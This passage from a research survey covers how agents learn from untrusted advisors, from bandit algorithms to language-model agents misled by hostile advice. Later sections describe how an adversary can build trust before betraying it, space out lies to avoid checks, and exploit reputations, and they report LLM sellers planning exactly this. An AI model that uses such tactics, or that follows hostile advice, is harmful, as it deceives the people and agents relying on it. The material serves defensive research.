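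1. With probability 1 − γ, it picks an advisor at random, in proportion to the weights, and follows that advisor's suggestion. Otherwise, it picks any action at random.
2. It divides the reward by the probability it had of choosing that action.
3. It credits this amount to every advisor who suggested the action. The other advisors get nothing.
4. It multiplies each advisor's weight by exp(γ × credit / K), where K is the number of actions.

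In a small case with γ = 0.1, operator A recommends the north entrance and operator B the south one. The original proof also requires a dummy advisor that gives each of the five entrances a 20% chance. With equal weights, the robot has a 38% chance of going north, a 38% chance of going south and an 8% chance of using each of the others. It goes north and finds a survivor, so the reward of 1 is divided by the probability of going north, which gives 1 / 0.38 = 2.63. A's weight rises from 1 to exp(0.1 × 2.63 / 5) = 1.054. The dummy gets a fifth of the credit, so its weight rises to 1.011, while B's stays at 1. If the operators disagree in the same way next time, the robot will go north with a probability of 38.9% and south with a probability of 37.3%.

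Dividing by the probability makes up for the results the robot doesn't see. If the robot follows B only one time in ten, a success from following B counts as 10 points, because the robot doesn't see how B would have done the other nine times. A failure changes no weights, so poor advisors lose influence only because better ones gain it.

Over T rounds with N advisors, EXP4's expected reward falls short of the best advisor's by at most

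$$\sqrt{2\,T K \ln N}$$

For the ten operators and five entrances, this gives:

| Searches | Largest expected shortfall | Per search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 152 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 480 | 0.048 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,799 | 0.005 |

The guarantee is nearly useless for 100 searches and quite strong for 10,000. The original theorem gave a bound of about 890 points for 10,000 searches, and later analysis reduced it to 480. A variant of EXP4 in *Explore no more* (2015) has a bound whose main term is twice as large, but it holds with high probability, not just on average.

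According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), the bound holds however the advisors arrive at their advice, even if the advice depends on the agent's past choices. It also holds when the advisors make the same mistakes, which misled the learners with several trainers.

No algorithm can do much better than EXP4 in the worst case. Chase, Ito and Mehalel proved in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (2025) that the smallest achievable regret grows in proportion to √(TK ln(N/K)) when there are more advisors than actions. With 1,000 advisors and five actions, replacing ln N with ln(N/K) would shrink EXP4's bound by only about an eighth. Their proof hides one advisor who is slightly better than chance among many who guess. It divides the advisors into groups that recommend different actions. The learner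 sees only the result of its own action, so it has to test one group after another.

### When the best advisor is poor

EXP4's guarantee is relative to the best advisor, who may not be good. If the best of the ten operators finds a survivor in 30% of searches, EXP4 guarantees a success rate of only about 25% over 10,000 searches. A robot that would have succeeded 60% of the time on its own could lose more than half of its successes while the guarantee still held.

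The robot can avoid this by counting its own judgement as an eleventh advisor, which raises the bound only from 480 to 490. The guarantee then also covers acting without advice. Because the bound depends on N only through its logarithm, a designer can add many more advisors this way. Even a million would raise the bound only to about 1,175, although tracking their weights would take a lot of computation.

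Artificial advisors can also combine other people's advice with the robot's own. In the earlier example with easy and hard junctions, EXP4's benchmark would be 80% if its only advisors were the robot and the operator. Adding the rule "follow the operator when less than 80% sure" as a third advisor raises the benchmark to 87.5%. The designer still has to come up with the rule, but EXP4 can learn whether it works.

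A single best advisor is also a weak benchmark if reliability changes. Auer and colleagues give another algorithm, Exp3.S, whose benchmark can switch advisors a limited number of times. With ten advisors and four changes of the best one, the bound on its expected shortfall against that benchmark is 0.64 points per search over 10,000 searches, which is too loose to be useful, and about 0.08 over a million. The agents that inferred λ in Tag recovered from a change much sooner, but they relied on a model of how advisors make mistakes.

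### When choices have lasting effects

EXP4 treats each round as separate from the last, but inside a building, each turn determines which junction the robot reaches next. Suppose there are two junctions in a row. Operator A would go left at both and operator B would go right at both, and either route leads to the survivor. One left turn and one right turn, in either order, lead to a dead end. A robot that picks an operator at random at each junction, with equal chances, will fail half the time, although it would always succeed if it followed the same operator at both.

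The results are also misleading. If the robot follows A to the left and then B to the right, the dead end makes B look unreliable. But the robot is judging B's advice in a state that A's advice produced, and B would never have sent it left. B's suggestion was bad at the second junction, so low regret measured junction by junction doesn't show that the robot did as well as it would have by following one operator throughout.

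In Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill (2013), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Policy Advice*, the solution is to follow one advisor for a long stretch. Each advisor supplies a complete policy, and the algorithm, RLPA, does the following:

1. It gives each policy an optimistic score, which is its average reward so far plus a margin for uncertainty. The margin shrinks with experience and includes an allowance for every time the policy had to take over from another.
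2. It runs the policy with the highest score, usually until it has doubled that policy's total number of steps.
3. If the rewards fall further below the earlier average than the margins allow, it stops early and sets the policy aside.
4. From time to time, it brings back every policy and starts a new trial, twice as long as the last. This protects the best policy from permanent exclusion if the early margins were too small.

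Over a long stretch, the effects of the previous policy wear off, so the average mostly reflects states that the current policy produces. Azar and colleagues prove that the regret against the best of m policies grows roughly as √(Tm), regardless of how many states the task has.

But the constants in the proof are so large that, with four policies and 95% confidence, the bound exceeds the greatest possible loss until about 50 million steps. RLPA did much better than the bound in a simulated grid with 64 cells. Over 100,000 steps, it had lower regret than an algorithm that learned without advice and another that received four complete models of the grid, one of them correct. The test favoured RLPA, because one of its four policies was optimal.

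The proof also assumes that the best policy earns the same long-run average reward wherever it starts, so that policy must be able to recover from any situation the other policies create.

### A different best advisor in each place

RLPA competes with the best single policy, but one operator may know the ground floor and another the upper floors. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, use a stronger benchmark. For each state, they take the highest total reward that any of the advisors would earn by controlling the robot from there to the end:

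$$f^{\max}(s) = \max_k V^k(s)$$

Vᵏ(s) is the total reward advisor k is expected to collect from state s, and f^max(s) is the highest of these values among the advisors. An agent that always follows the advisor with the highest value in its current state does at least as well as every advisor. But if one advisor is best everywhere, the agent only copies that advisor, including its mistakes. Cheng and colleagues therefore have the agent choose the action that maximizes the sum of the immediate reward and f^max of the next state.

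Suppose each move loses 1 point. If the robot goes right, operator A would earn 7 points from the next junction and B would earn 5. If it goes left, A would earn 5 and B would earn 9. Both operators would go right here, which is worth 6 points with A in control and 4 with B. Going left and then letting B take control is worth 8, so the robot can beat both operators by choosing an action that neither would recommend.

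In practice, the robot doesn't know these values, so the MAMBA algorithm estimates them during training. The robot follows its own policy until a randomly chosen moment, when a randomly chosen advisor takes over and finishes the run. The reward after the handover shows how well that advisor does from a state the robot reached. This avoids the mistake with operator B, but the advisors have to take control, and a human operator may not have time for hundreds of handovers.

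The guarantee covers the best policy the robot finds during training. On average over starting states, its value is at least that of the benchmark, minus three possible losses:

- The robot's form of policy may be too simple to express the right choices.
- Noise in the training data causes a loss that shrinks as training continues.
- Systematic errors in the estimated advisor values cause a loss that more training of the policy doesn't remove.

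Cheng and colleagues tested MAMBA on four simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole and making a four-legged robot run. The advisors were partly trained neural networks, whose scores in the pole task ranged from 9 to 87. MAMBA did better than both learning without advice and an established method that learned from the best advisor alone. Adding weaker advisors often helped further, because an advisor with a low overall score can still be the best in some states. The benefit was smaller in the more complex tasks, where the robot had to spread the same experience over more value estimates.

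*Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that MAMBA needs a lot of experience because it chooses advisors at random, and that it isn't robust when all of them are poor. As a remedy, the paper proposes adding the learner's own policy to the set of advisors, much as the robot could count itself as an eleventh advisor in EXP4.

MAMBA's guarantee doesn't limit losses during training. Every run starts from the beginning, so a robot that drives into a shaft in simulation can try again.

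### Good results with good advice, limited losses with bad advice

A robot in a real building can't restart, but it may have a cautious policy that its designers have already tested, such as driving slowly along the walls. The benchmark can then include this trusted policy as well as the advisor.

Researchers describe such methods with two numbers that compare the agent's total cost with the lowest achievable cost. A method is k-consistent if its cost is at most k times the minimum when the advice is perfect, and l-robust if its cost is at most l times the minimum however bad the advice is.

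A standard example shows why the two conflict. A skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $100, and doesn't know how long the season will last. A forecast says it will last well over 100 days. If the forecast is right, the best choice is to buy on the first day. The worst case is a season that ends on the day the skier buys.

| Skier buys on | Cost relative to the best choice, forecast right | Cost relative to the best choice, worst case |
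|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Day 10 | 1.09 | 10.9 |
| Day 50 | 1.49 | 2.98 |
| Day 100 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

*Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) proves that any fixed rule that is (1 + c)-consistent, for c between 0 and 1, is at best about (1 + 1/c)-robust. The skier can't wait to find out whether the forecast is right, because a right forecast and a wrong one look the same while the season lasts. Choosing the purchase day at random improves the trade-off but doesn't remove it. A skier who does this can achieve an average ratio of about 1.27 with a correct forecast and 2.54 in the worst case, whereas a fixed rule with the same consistency would have a worst case of about 4.7.

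Consistency and robustness also don't measure performance in the most common case, when the advice is slightly wrong. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey, points out that a method with the best possible combination of the two can still perform badly when the error is small. It recommends also checking how quickly performance worsens as the error grows.

### Limiting how far the advisor can move the robot

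Li, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Black-Box Advice*, apply these ideas to MDPs whose costs and rules can change over time. At each step, their algorithm, PROP, does the following:

1. It gets one action from the trusted policy and one from the advisor.
2. It sets a trust limit, which is the furthest it may move from the trusted action.
3. It takes the action closest to the advisor's suggestion within that limit.

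If the trusted policy recommends driving at 2 km/h, the advisor recommends 6 km/h and the limit on deviating from the trusted policy is 1 km/h, the robot drives at 3 km/h. When the choice is between separate actions such as left and right, PROP applies the limit to their probabilities.

If PROP sees only the suggested action, it sets the limit to a fixed share w of the gap between the two recommendations. With w = 0 it always follows the trusted policy, and with w = 1 it always follows the advisor. Let ROB be the trusted policy's own worst-case ratio, and D the size of the range of possible actions. Li and colleagues prove that PROP is then

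$$\bigl(1 + O((1-w)D)\bigr)\text{-consistent and } \bigl(\mathrm{ROB} + O(wD)\bigr)\text{-robust}$$

where O(·) hides constant factors. A larger share improves the first number and worsens the second. They also prove that PROP with a fixed share can't do substantially better on both at once. This doesn't rule out some other method that sees only actions, and they name the lack of such an analysis as a limitation.

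A fixed share also prevents the robot from benefiting from experience. Even if the advice is perfect for a thousand steps, the robot keeps moving part of the way back towards the trusted action. It can't decide what to do from search times alone, because either bad advice or a difficult building may make a search slow.

### Using the advisor's forecasts

The robot can tell these apart better if the advisor also supplies its action values, which here are forecasts of the total remaining cost after each action. PROP checks them for surprises. The surprise at step s is

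$$\delta_s = c_{s-1} + \min_v \tilde{Q}_s(x_s, v) - \tilde{Q}_{s-1}(x_{s-1}, u_{s-1})$$

This is the cost of the last step, plus the advisor's new forecast, minus its previous forecast for the action u that the robot actually took in state x. PROP then sets the trust limit to

$$R_t = \max\Bigl(0,\; \lVert \tilde{u}_t - \bar{u}_t \rVert - \frac{\beta}{L} \sum_{s=1}^{t} \delta_s\Bigr)$$

where ũ is the advisor's action, ū is the trusted action, L is a limit on how steeply the forecasts change with the action, and β is a setting that the designer chooses.

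Suppose the advisor first forecasts that the search will take 20 minutes, then after 8 minutes forecasts another 18. If the robot has followed the advice throughout, the surprises add up to the overrun, which is 8 + 18 − 20 = 6 minutes. If each minute of overrun lowers the limit by 0.5 km/h, the limit falls from the full gap of 4 km/h to 1 km/h, and the robot slows from 6 km/h to 3 km/h. Once the overrun reaches 8 minutes, the robot follows the trusted policy alone. If the robot has moved away from the advice, the formula uses the forecast for what the robot did, so its caution doesn't lower its trust in the advisor.

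Li and colleagues prove that for some value of β, PROP with these forecasts is 1-consistent and (ROB + o(1))-robust. This means that it matches the lowest achievable cost when the advice is perfect, and that its guarantee under bad advice is almost as good as the trusted policy's, with the difference shrinking towards zero as the task gets longer.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the lowest achievable cost is 100, the trusted policy's cost is 150 and a bad advisor's is 400. Suppose also that the cost of mixing two policies is the average of their costs, weighted by each policy's share, and that discovering the advice is bad adds 30 to the adaptive robot's cost.

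| | Perfect advice | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy alone | 150 | 150 |
| Advisor alone | 100 | 400 |
| Fixed share, w = 0.5 | 125 | 275 |
| Fixed share, w = 0.1 | 145 | 175 |
| Limit based on forecasts | 100 | 180 |

In this short task, the cautious fixed share does slightly better with the bad advisor. If the task were ten times as long, the fixed share would cost 1,750 and the adaptive robot only 1,530, because the robot has to learn that the advisor is bad only once.

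The theorem gives no rule for choosing β. Its "perfect advice" also requires perfect forecasts as well as perfect actions. If an advisor always picks the best action but forecasts only half the true cost, the overrun will grow and PROP will stop following the advice. The search robot's planner made a similar mistake when it stopped trusting the operator who knew about the narrow passage, but that mistake came from errors in the robot's values rather than the advisor's.

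### Mistakes that fade

PROP needs a trusted policy, and its guarantee is only as good as that policy's. When a system's mechanics are well understood, engineers can often design a suitable controller and prove how well it works, but there may be no such controller for a search robot in a collapsed building.

The effects of a mistake must also fade once the trusted policy is back in control. If two copies of the robot follow the trusted policy but one has just taken a wrong turn, Li and colleagues require that the differences between them, added up from then on, never exceed a fixed multiple of the initial difference. For example, a difference that halves at every step adds up to twice its initial size.

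For tasks with a limited number of states, a simple sufficient condition is that the trusted policy can go from any state to any other in one step with at least some minimum probability. With ten states and a minimum of 5%, the difference between the copies at least halves at each step. A weaker version of the condition allows several steps. The condition fails for a robot at the bottom of a shaft, because it can't reach any other state.

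Other kinds of memory can also keep the effects from fading. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) study repeated games against an opponent who learns from the agent's moves. With accurate advice about the opponent, the agent can commit to a strategy that steers the opponent towards a favourable response. They show that, in general, no method can guarantee both nearly the full benefit of this when the advice is roughly accurate and low regret when it is inaccurate.

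When a learner buys advice, a guarantee about each purchase doesn't limit the total loss, because an early answer can change everything that follows. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own certificate.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Suppose the robot must choose between two doors. One leads to a part of the building where it will earn 1 point per step for the next 10,000 steps. Behind the other, the floor gives way and it earns nothing more. One advisor recommends the left door and another the right, and the robot has no information about either advisor.

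Whatever method the robot uses, it chooses the left door with some probability p. Its expected loss is 10,000p if the left door is the bad one and 10,000(1 − p) if the right door is. One of these must be at least 5,000, or half a point per step, and this rate stays the same however long the task lasts. By comparison, EXP4's regret in 10,000 separate searches was at most 0.048 per search. The robot learns from its mistake which advisor was right but can no longer use that knowledge.

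Limiting trust or experimentation to small amounts doesn't protect the robot. If it follows a hostile advisor with a probability of only 1% at each step, and the advisor always recommends the shaft, it has a 99% chance of being in the shaft after 500 steps. EXP4 could drive the robot into the shaft even if no advisor recommended it. With the setting that suits 10,000 rounds in the original theorem, its random choices alone give each of the five actions a probability of about 0.5% per round, and a 99% chance of being chosen at least once in 1,000 rounds.

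An agent that learns only from its own mistakes can guarantee a small loss only if no single mistake causes a large one. Otherwise it needs information from another source, and recent work on untrusted policies offers several ways to get it.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies a learner that hands control to an expert in unfamiliar conditions, like a self-driving car that calls on its driver. It distinguishes performance up to the handover from performance over the whole trip, which includes what the expert can still achieve. A car that hands over just before an unavoidable crash may do well on the first measure but not on the second. The paper's guarantee for the whole trip means the learner doesn't bring the system into an unrecoverable state before handing over.

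When permanent damage is gradual and measurable, the agent can track it. In *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026), every use of a battery consumes some of its life. The algorithm simulates what a robust policy and the advisor would each have done so far. It takes the most robust action that keeps its reward close enough to the advisor's. This requirement becomes stricter if the algorithm has used more battery life than the advisor would have, because the advisor could still earn reward from the life it saved.

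*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) combines a learned policy with a trusted fallback that provably reaches a goal and stays there. Like PROP, the method uses the learned policy's own value estimates, here to choose between the two policies at each step. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the combination still reaches the goal, and the observed success rate was 100% in four simulated tasks. But the method doesn't detect or prevent forbidden states along the way, so it wouldn't stop a robot from crossing a dangerous area to reach the survivor.

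Malaniya and colleagues contrast this with shielding, which rejects or replaces any action that breaks a formal safety rule. A shield can keep the robot out of the shaft whatever its advisors recommend, without the robot having to fall in first to learn about the danger. But someone has to write the rule beforehand, and the robot has to recognise the shaft before it reaches the edge.

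## Language-model agents given helpful and hostile advice

When a language model chooses an agent's actions, advice arrives as text, so a hostile advisor can argue for a bad action, which the advisors discussed so far could not do. Such an agent usually has no computed action values or tested fallback policy, so it has to judge both the suggestion and the argument by reading them.

Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested how well these agents tell good advice from bad. They used three kinds of task:

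- In web navigation (four tasks), the agent follows links from page to page to find a safe, free demo of a video game. It fails if it reaches a virus or runs out of moves.
- In online shopping (ten tasks), it picks the best of four listings for the same kind of item and has to avoid scams.
- In code merging (ten tasks), it decides which of four proposed changes to add to a program without making the program unsafe.

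Robinson and colleagues used GPT-5 as the advisor, told it which choice to argue for or against, and asked for one or two sentences of reasons. In one shopping task, a 1969 Chevrolet Camaro was on sale for about half the price of similar cars. The helpful advisor advised caution because the price was so low, while the hostile one praised the bargain. The agents knew only that the recommendation came from "another player".

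The table shows the share of tasks that each agent solved, averaged over the three kinds:

| Agent | No advice | Hostile advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 67.2% | 30.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.9% | 23.3% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73.3% | 25.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74.4% | 46.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.7% | 28.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.7% | 30.0% | 75.0% |
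| **Average** | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Hostile advice lowered the average by 40.6 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. In the shopping tasks, agents with a hostile advisor found the best deal 21.7% of the time, slightly less often than if they had picked at random.

Skill at the tasks did not predict resistance to bad advice. DeepSeek and Gemini both solved every web task on their own, but with a hostile advisor DeepSeek solved 25% and Gemini 75%. Hostile advice lowered Claude Opus 4.8's code-merging score only from 70% to 60%, yet the model failed every web task.

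These comparisons between models are tentative. There were only four web tasks, so the gap between DeepSeek and Gemini is just two tasks, and the models' overall scores without advice were too similar to show much about the effect of skill. The harm from hostile advice is better established, because it appeared for every model in every kind of task. Still, all the advice came from one model, and a different advisor might be more or less persuasive.

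### Agents that follow advice they would rate as bad

Robinson and colleagues separately asked the models to rate where a suggested action would lead, from −1 (failure) to +1 (success). The helpful advisor's suggestions averaged +0.54 and the hostile advisor's −0.47, and all six models rated the helpful ones higher. So the agents followed hostile suggestions even though they could judge where those suggestions would lead.

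Robinson and colleagues attribute this to a naive trust in others. They suggest the trust may come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people like and so can also reward agreement with people who are wrong. But they didn't compare models before and after this training, so its role remains a guess.

It may also have been reasonable for the agents to trust the advisor at first. An agent that is right 71% of the time should follow a contrary suggestion from an advisor it expects to be right more often than that, and the instructions didn't mention that the advisor might be hostile. This could explain why an agent follows an advisor it knows nothing about, but not why it ignores its own low opinion of the suggested action, which is evidence about the advisor.

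Another possibility is that the arguments misled the agents. The ratings concerned where an action would lead, but the acting agent had also read an argument for it. In one code task, the hostile advisor claimed that the safe change would let through certain oddly written web addresses. An agent could rate that change correctly on its own and then believe the false claim. Testing the same suggestions with and without reasons would help separate trust in the advisor from belief in the argument.

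Some of the effect may not need an advisor at all. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, let models answer a question, inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer, and asked again. They varied only who seemed to be speaking:

| Inserted text | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| "The answer is B", with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
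| The same answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Repeating a correct answer without attributing it to a speaker also worked, correcting 63.1% of initial mistakes. The models seem to treat an assertion in the prompt as evidence, regardless of its source. However, Hu and Qu tested only small open models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters), and six repeated lines are a cruder influence than GPT-5's arguments.

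The agents may also have had too little chance to reason, because Robinson and colleagues told them to reply with only a number or letter. In a different experiment, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (*LLMs Trust Their Own*, 2026) showed 12 open models a wrong answer that all seven peers supported. The models adopted it in 13.3% of cases when they had to answer directly and in 6.7% when they first reasoned step by step.

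More reasoning doesn't always help, though. In an earlier version of *Under the Influence*, which used the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, models wrote more reasoning when the advice was malicious, but the advice still led them to fail.

"Over-trust" therefore fairly describes what the agents did, but the experiment doesn't establish its cause, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the agents started with too much trust in advisors, a warning might be enough. If false arguments misled them, it would be safer to evaluate the suggested action without showing the agent the argument.

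### Labels that change how much advice counts

Whether a language model follows advice can depend on who is said to have given it. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions along with an answer that nine friends, nine experts or nine other language models had supposedly agreed on. The answer was right half the time, whatever the label. On reading questions, the models followed a wrong answer 36.5% of the time when it was attributed to experts and 16.0% when it was attributed to language models. On moral questions, the figures were 63.9% and 38.7%.

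Friends influenced the agents about as much as other language models did, which suggests that the agents don't defer to people in general. Giving more weight to experts is sensible if nothing else is known about them. But a hostile advisor can claim to be an expert, and this makes an agent that can't check the claim easier to mislead.

Even meaningless group labels affected how often a model followed wrong answers. Soffer and colleagues told a model that it belonged to "Group Blue" and that its peers belonged to Blue or Green. The model followed a unanimous wrong answer 16.4% of the time when the peers were Blue and 4.2% when they were Green. Averaged over these and other groupings, adding a peer from the other group who gave the correct answer raised the rate at which the model followed its own group's wrong answer from 16.7% to 21.4%. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of these effects.

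Discussion among agents can also let false claims through. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), GPT-4.1 identified every piece of planted misinformation when it had the full news article. When a group of GPT-4.1 agents discussed the same article with one malicious member, 58.9% of their final reports contained misinformation. This gap resembles the one Robinson and colleagues found, but it may have a different cause, because each honest agent had only part of the article. The group had enough information to reject the false claim, but an individual agent may not have.

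### Keeping the argument away from the decision

Robinson and colleagues propose a "vigilance harness", a program that splits the decision into separate queries to the same model. At each step, it does the following:

1. One query reads the advice and extracts the suggested action.
2. Another query, which doesn't see the advice, rates where that action would lead. This rating is v, between −1 and +1.
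3. A third query sees neither the advice nor the rating and chooses the agent's own action.
4. The program uses v to update its trust in the advisor, λ.
5. If the two actions differ, the program follows the advice only if λ is greater than the agent's own competence, τ.

Here λ is the probability that the advisor is helpful, not the rationality coefficient from earlier sections, and τ is the share of tasks the agent can solve without advice. The last step resembles the rule from the junction example, but τ is an average, so the program overestimates the agent's reliability on hard decisions and underestimates it on easy ones.

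The update is a simple version of Bayesian inference about advisor types, with only two types, helpful and hostile. The program first computes

$$P = \frac{(1+v)\,\lambda}{(1+v)\,\lambda + (1-v)(1-\lambda)}$$

and then moves λ part of the way towards P:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|v|\,(P - \lambda)$$

A rating near zero therefore changes λ very little. From the starting value of 0.5, one update gives 0.5 + v|v|/4.

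Suppose τ is 0.7 and the advisor suggests something other than the agent's own choice. A suggestion rated 0.8 raises λ to 0.66, which is still below τ, so the program refuses the advice despite its high rating. A second suggestion with the same rating raises λ to about 0.77, and the program follows it.

Shopping and code merging require only one decision per task, so it matters whether λ carries over to the next task. Robinson and colleagues don't say, but their results suggest that λ resets to 0.5 for each task. When they set τ to 0.8, agents with a helpful advisor solved 68.3% of the code tasks, about the same as without advice. Helpful suggestions in these tasks had an average rating of +0.92, so if λ had carried over, two suggestions would have raised it above 0.8 and the agents would have started to benefit.

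If λ does restart, a single suggestion can raise it to 0.75 at most. An agent with a τ above 0.75 would therefore never follow contrary advice in these tasks, however good the advice looked. Grok 4.5 probably had a τ that high in code merging, where it solved 77% of the tasks unaided.

### What the protection costs

Robinson and colleagues compared the harness with a warning in the agent's instructions. The warning said that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative, and that the agent should follow the recommendation only if the agent believed it was correct.

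| | Hostile advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores advice | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Receives advice, no protection | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |

The harness recovered 36.4 points under hostile advice and lost 17.2 under helpful advice. The warning recovered 18.1 and lost 15.6. The harness also needs three queries per decision and produces more text than the warning does.

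A calculation from these averages suggests that the harness beats an unprotected agent only if more than about 32% of the advice is hostile. Above about 39%, the agent would do better to ignore all advice. Between these two figures, the harness scores less than half a point above the better of those two alternatives. The warning does not beat both alternatives at any hostile share.

With so few tasks, these thresholds are rough. If a designer has no idea how much advice will be hostile, ignoring advice gives better protection than the harness on these figures. Compared with ignoring advice, the harness gains 2.7 points if all the advice is helpful and loses 4.3 if it is all hostile.

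The averages hide a better result. Robinson and colleagues also tried a fixed τ of 0.5, which is below the agents' actual competence:

| | Shopping, hostile | Shopping, helpful | Code, hostile | Code, helpful | Web, hostile | Web, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores advice | 67.8% | 67.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| No protection | 21.7% | 91.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
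| Harness, τ = actual competence | 66.7% | 71.7% | 63.3% | 83.3% | 70.8% | 66.7% |
| Harness, τ = 0.5 | 58.3% | 93.3% | 55.0% | 100% | 45.8% | 33.3% |

In shopping and code merging, the harness with τ at 0.5 did better than the unprotected agent with either advisor, helpful or hostile. It would also do better than ignoring advice unless nearly three-quarters of the advice were hostile. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the harness works best when τ matches the agent's actual competence, but in these two tasks that setting lost most of the benefit of good advice.

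If λ starts at 0.5 for each decision, setting τ to 0.5 reduces the method to following the suggestion if its rating is positive. The success in shopping and code merging may therefore come mostly from rating the action without seeing the argument, rather than from tracking the advisor.

The same setting failed badly in web navigation, where agents with a helpful advisor solved only a third of the tasks. The models rated even the helpful advisor's links only +0.05 on average, perhaps because so many pages looked dangerous. As a result, trust in the advisor could fall when it should have risen. Agents may also have wasted moves by switching between the advisor's route and their own, much as the search robot reached a dead end by mixing two operators' directions.

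The same dependence on accurate ratings appears in Sokoban, where the models were worse at recognising harmful moves and the warning protected them from hostile advice better than the harness did.

### Trust built up in order to be abused

In these experiments, each advisor was either always helpful or always hostile. A patient adversary could give good advice until the agent trusts it and then mislead the agent when the stakes are highest.

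The harness is vulnerable to this when λ carries over between decisions. Suppose τ is 0.7 again, and the advisor makes four good suggestions, each rated +0.8. λ rises from 0.5 to 0.90. The fifth suggestion is harmful, and the model correctly rates it −0.8, but λ falls only to about 0.75. This is still above τ, so the program follows the suggestion despite its low rating. If the harmful suggestion is less obvious and is rated −0.47, the average for hostile advice in the experiment, two good suggestions beforehand are enough to keep λ above τ.

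The program makes this mistake because v affects the decision only through λ. It could avoid the mistake by refusing any suggestion with a negative rating, whatever the advisor's record. This rule would sometimes block a trusted advisor who knows something the agent doesn't, so the designer might allow exceptions when a mistake would do little harm.

Language models may attempt this kind of betrayal without being told to. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated a market in which model-controlled sellers depended on their reputations. When the experimenters probed the sellers' intentions, they found that every seller planned to exploit its reputation near the end of the game, when it had little left to lose, and about 63% intended to return under a new identity. These figures don't show how often the sellers would have carried out their plans.

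Agents also check a partner less once it has proved reliable. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured this in a game where four agents must assemble a password to escape. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's part. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, but if nobody submits a password, the game eliminates a random agent.

When one scripted teammate was always right, GPT-5.1 reduced its checks from 2.8 per game to 0.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 to 1.3. This saved coins, but a teammate who later turned hostile would have a good chance of going unchecked. In one version, the teammate failed twice after three reliable games. Claude Opus 4.6 then raised its checks to 2.5 per game, which would be too late if the first betrayal were fatal.

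Constant suspicion was worse in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash still made almost six checks per game even when the teammate was always right. When the teammate sometimes failed, Gemini's agents survived only 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1, and 99% of the Gemini agents' deaths happened because nobody submitted a password. A cautious agent would have done better in a game with a milder penalty for delay.

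After a failure, the models responded more to the pattern of a teammate's mistakes than to the number. When a teammate gave two wrong answers in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57% of its later checks at that teammate. When the two mistakes were four games apart, the share was 24%, about the same as if it had checked everyone equally. An adversary could therefore be checked less by spacing out its lies.

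An advisor without a good record may still sway agents by repeating itself. In *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), a simulation set in New York City, agents that gave in to a hostile advisor did so an average of 1.35 turns after first contact. The paper concludes that persistent influence does more damage than isolated bad suggestions. However, its analysis used rules of thumb to classify recorded conversations, and such a short delay leaves little time for trust to build.

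### Letting current evidence override a reputation

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a voting system for groups of agents that answer the same question, where some agents may build a reputation before attacking. In its example, seven agents answer a maths problem correctly and three answer it wrongly. If votes are weighted only by past performance and the three have the best records, they can outvote the other seven.

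MiniRep therefore adjusts each agent's weight based on how well its current answer agrees with the others, a small language model's assessment of whether the answer looks correct, and any signs of manipulation. It also limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same underlying model, so that an attacker can't control the outcome just by adding copies.

Under attack, the system answered 62.0% of a set of maths problems correctly, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative. It beat every alternative in 84 of 112 attack conditions. But agreement among agents is a useful check only while most of the other agents are honest and don't share the same mistake. An agent with a single advisor can't use this check, so it depends on its own assessment of the suggestion.

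Outcomes provide a check that doesn't depend on the agent's opinion. Like BaRe-Mem, *Σ-Mem* (2026) updates its record of each peer after learning whether the peer's answers were correct. The harness has no such feedback, so if the model consistently misjudges an action, nothing corrects its trust in an advisor who recommends that action.

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) obtains this feedback by asking questions with known answers. The system's owner scores each agent on ten questions at the start, and then on a random 20% of later ones. If a hostile agent can't tell which questions are scored, each lie has a one-in-five chance of damaging its standing. That should discourage frequent lying, but an agent that needs to lie only once will usually avoid a penalty.

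Models can also learn to make better use of a peer's record. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models that had one peer who was always right and another who was always wrong. The training consistently improved their use of peers' answers. However, no peer with a good record turned hostile during training, so a model could learn to trust the record completely. An adversary could exploit that trust by building a good record before giving hostile advice.

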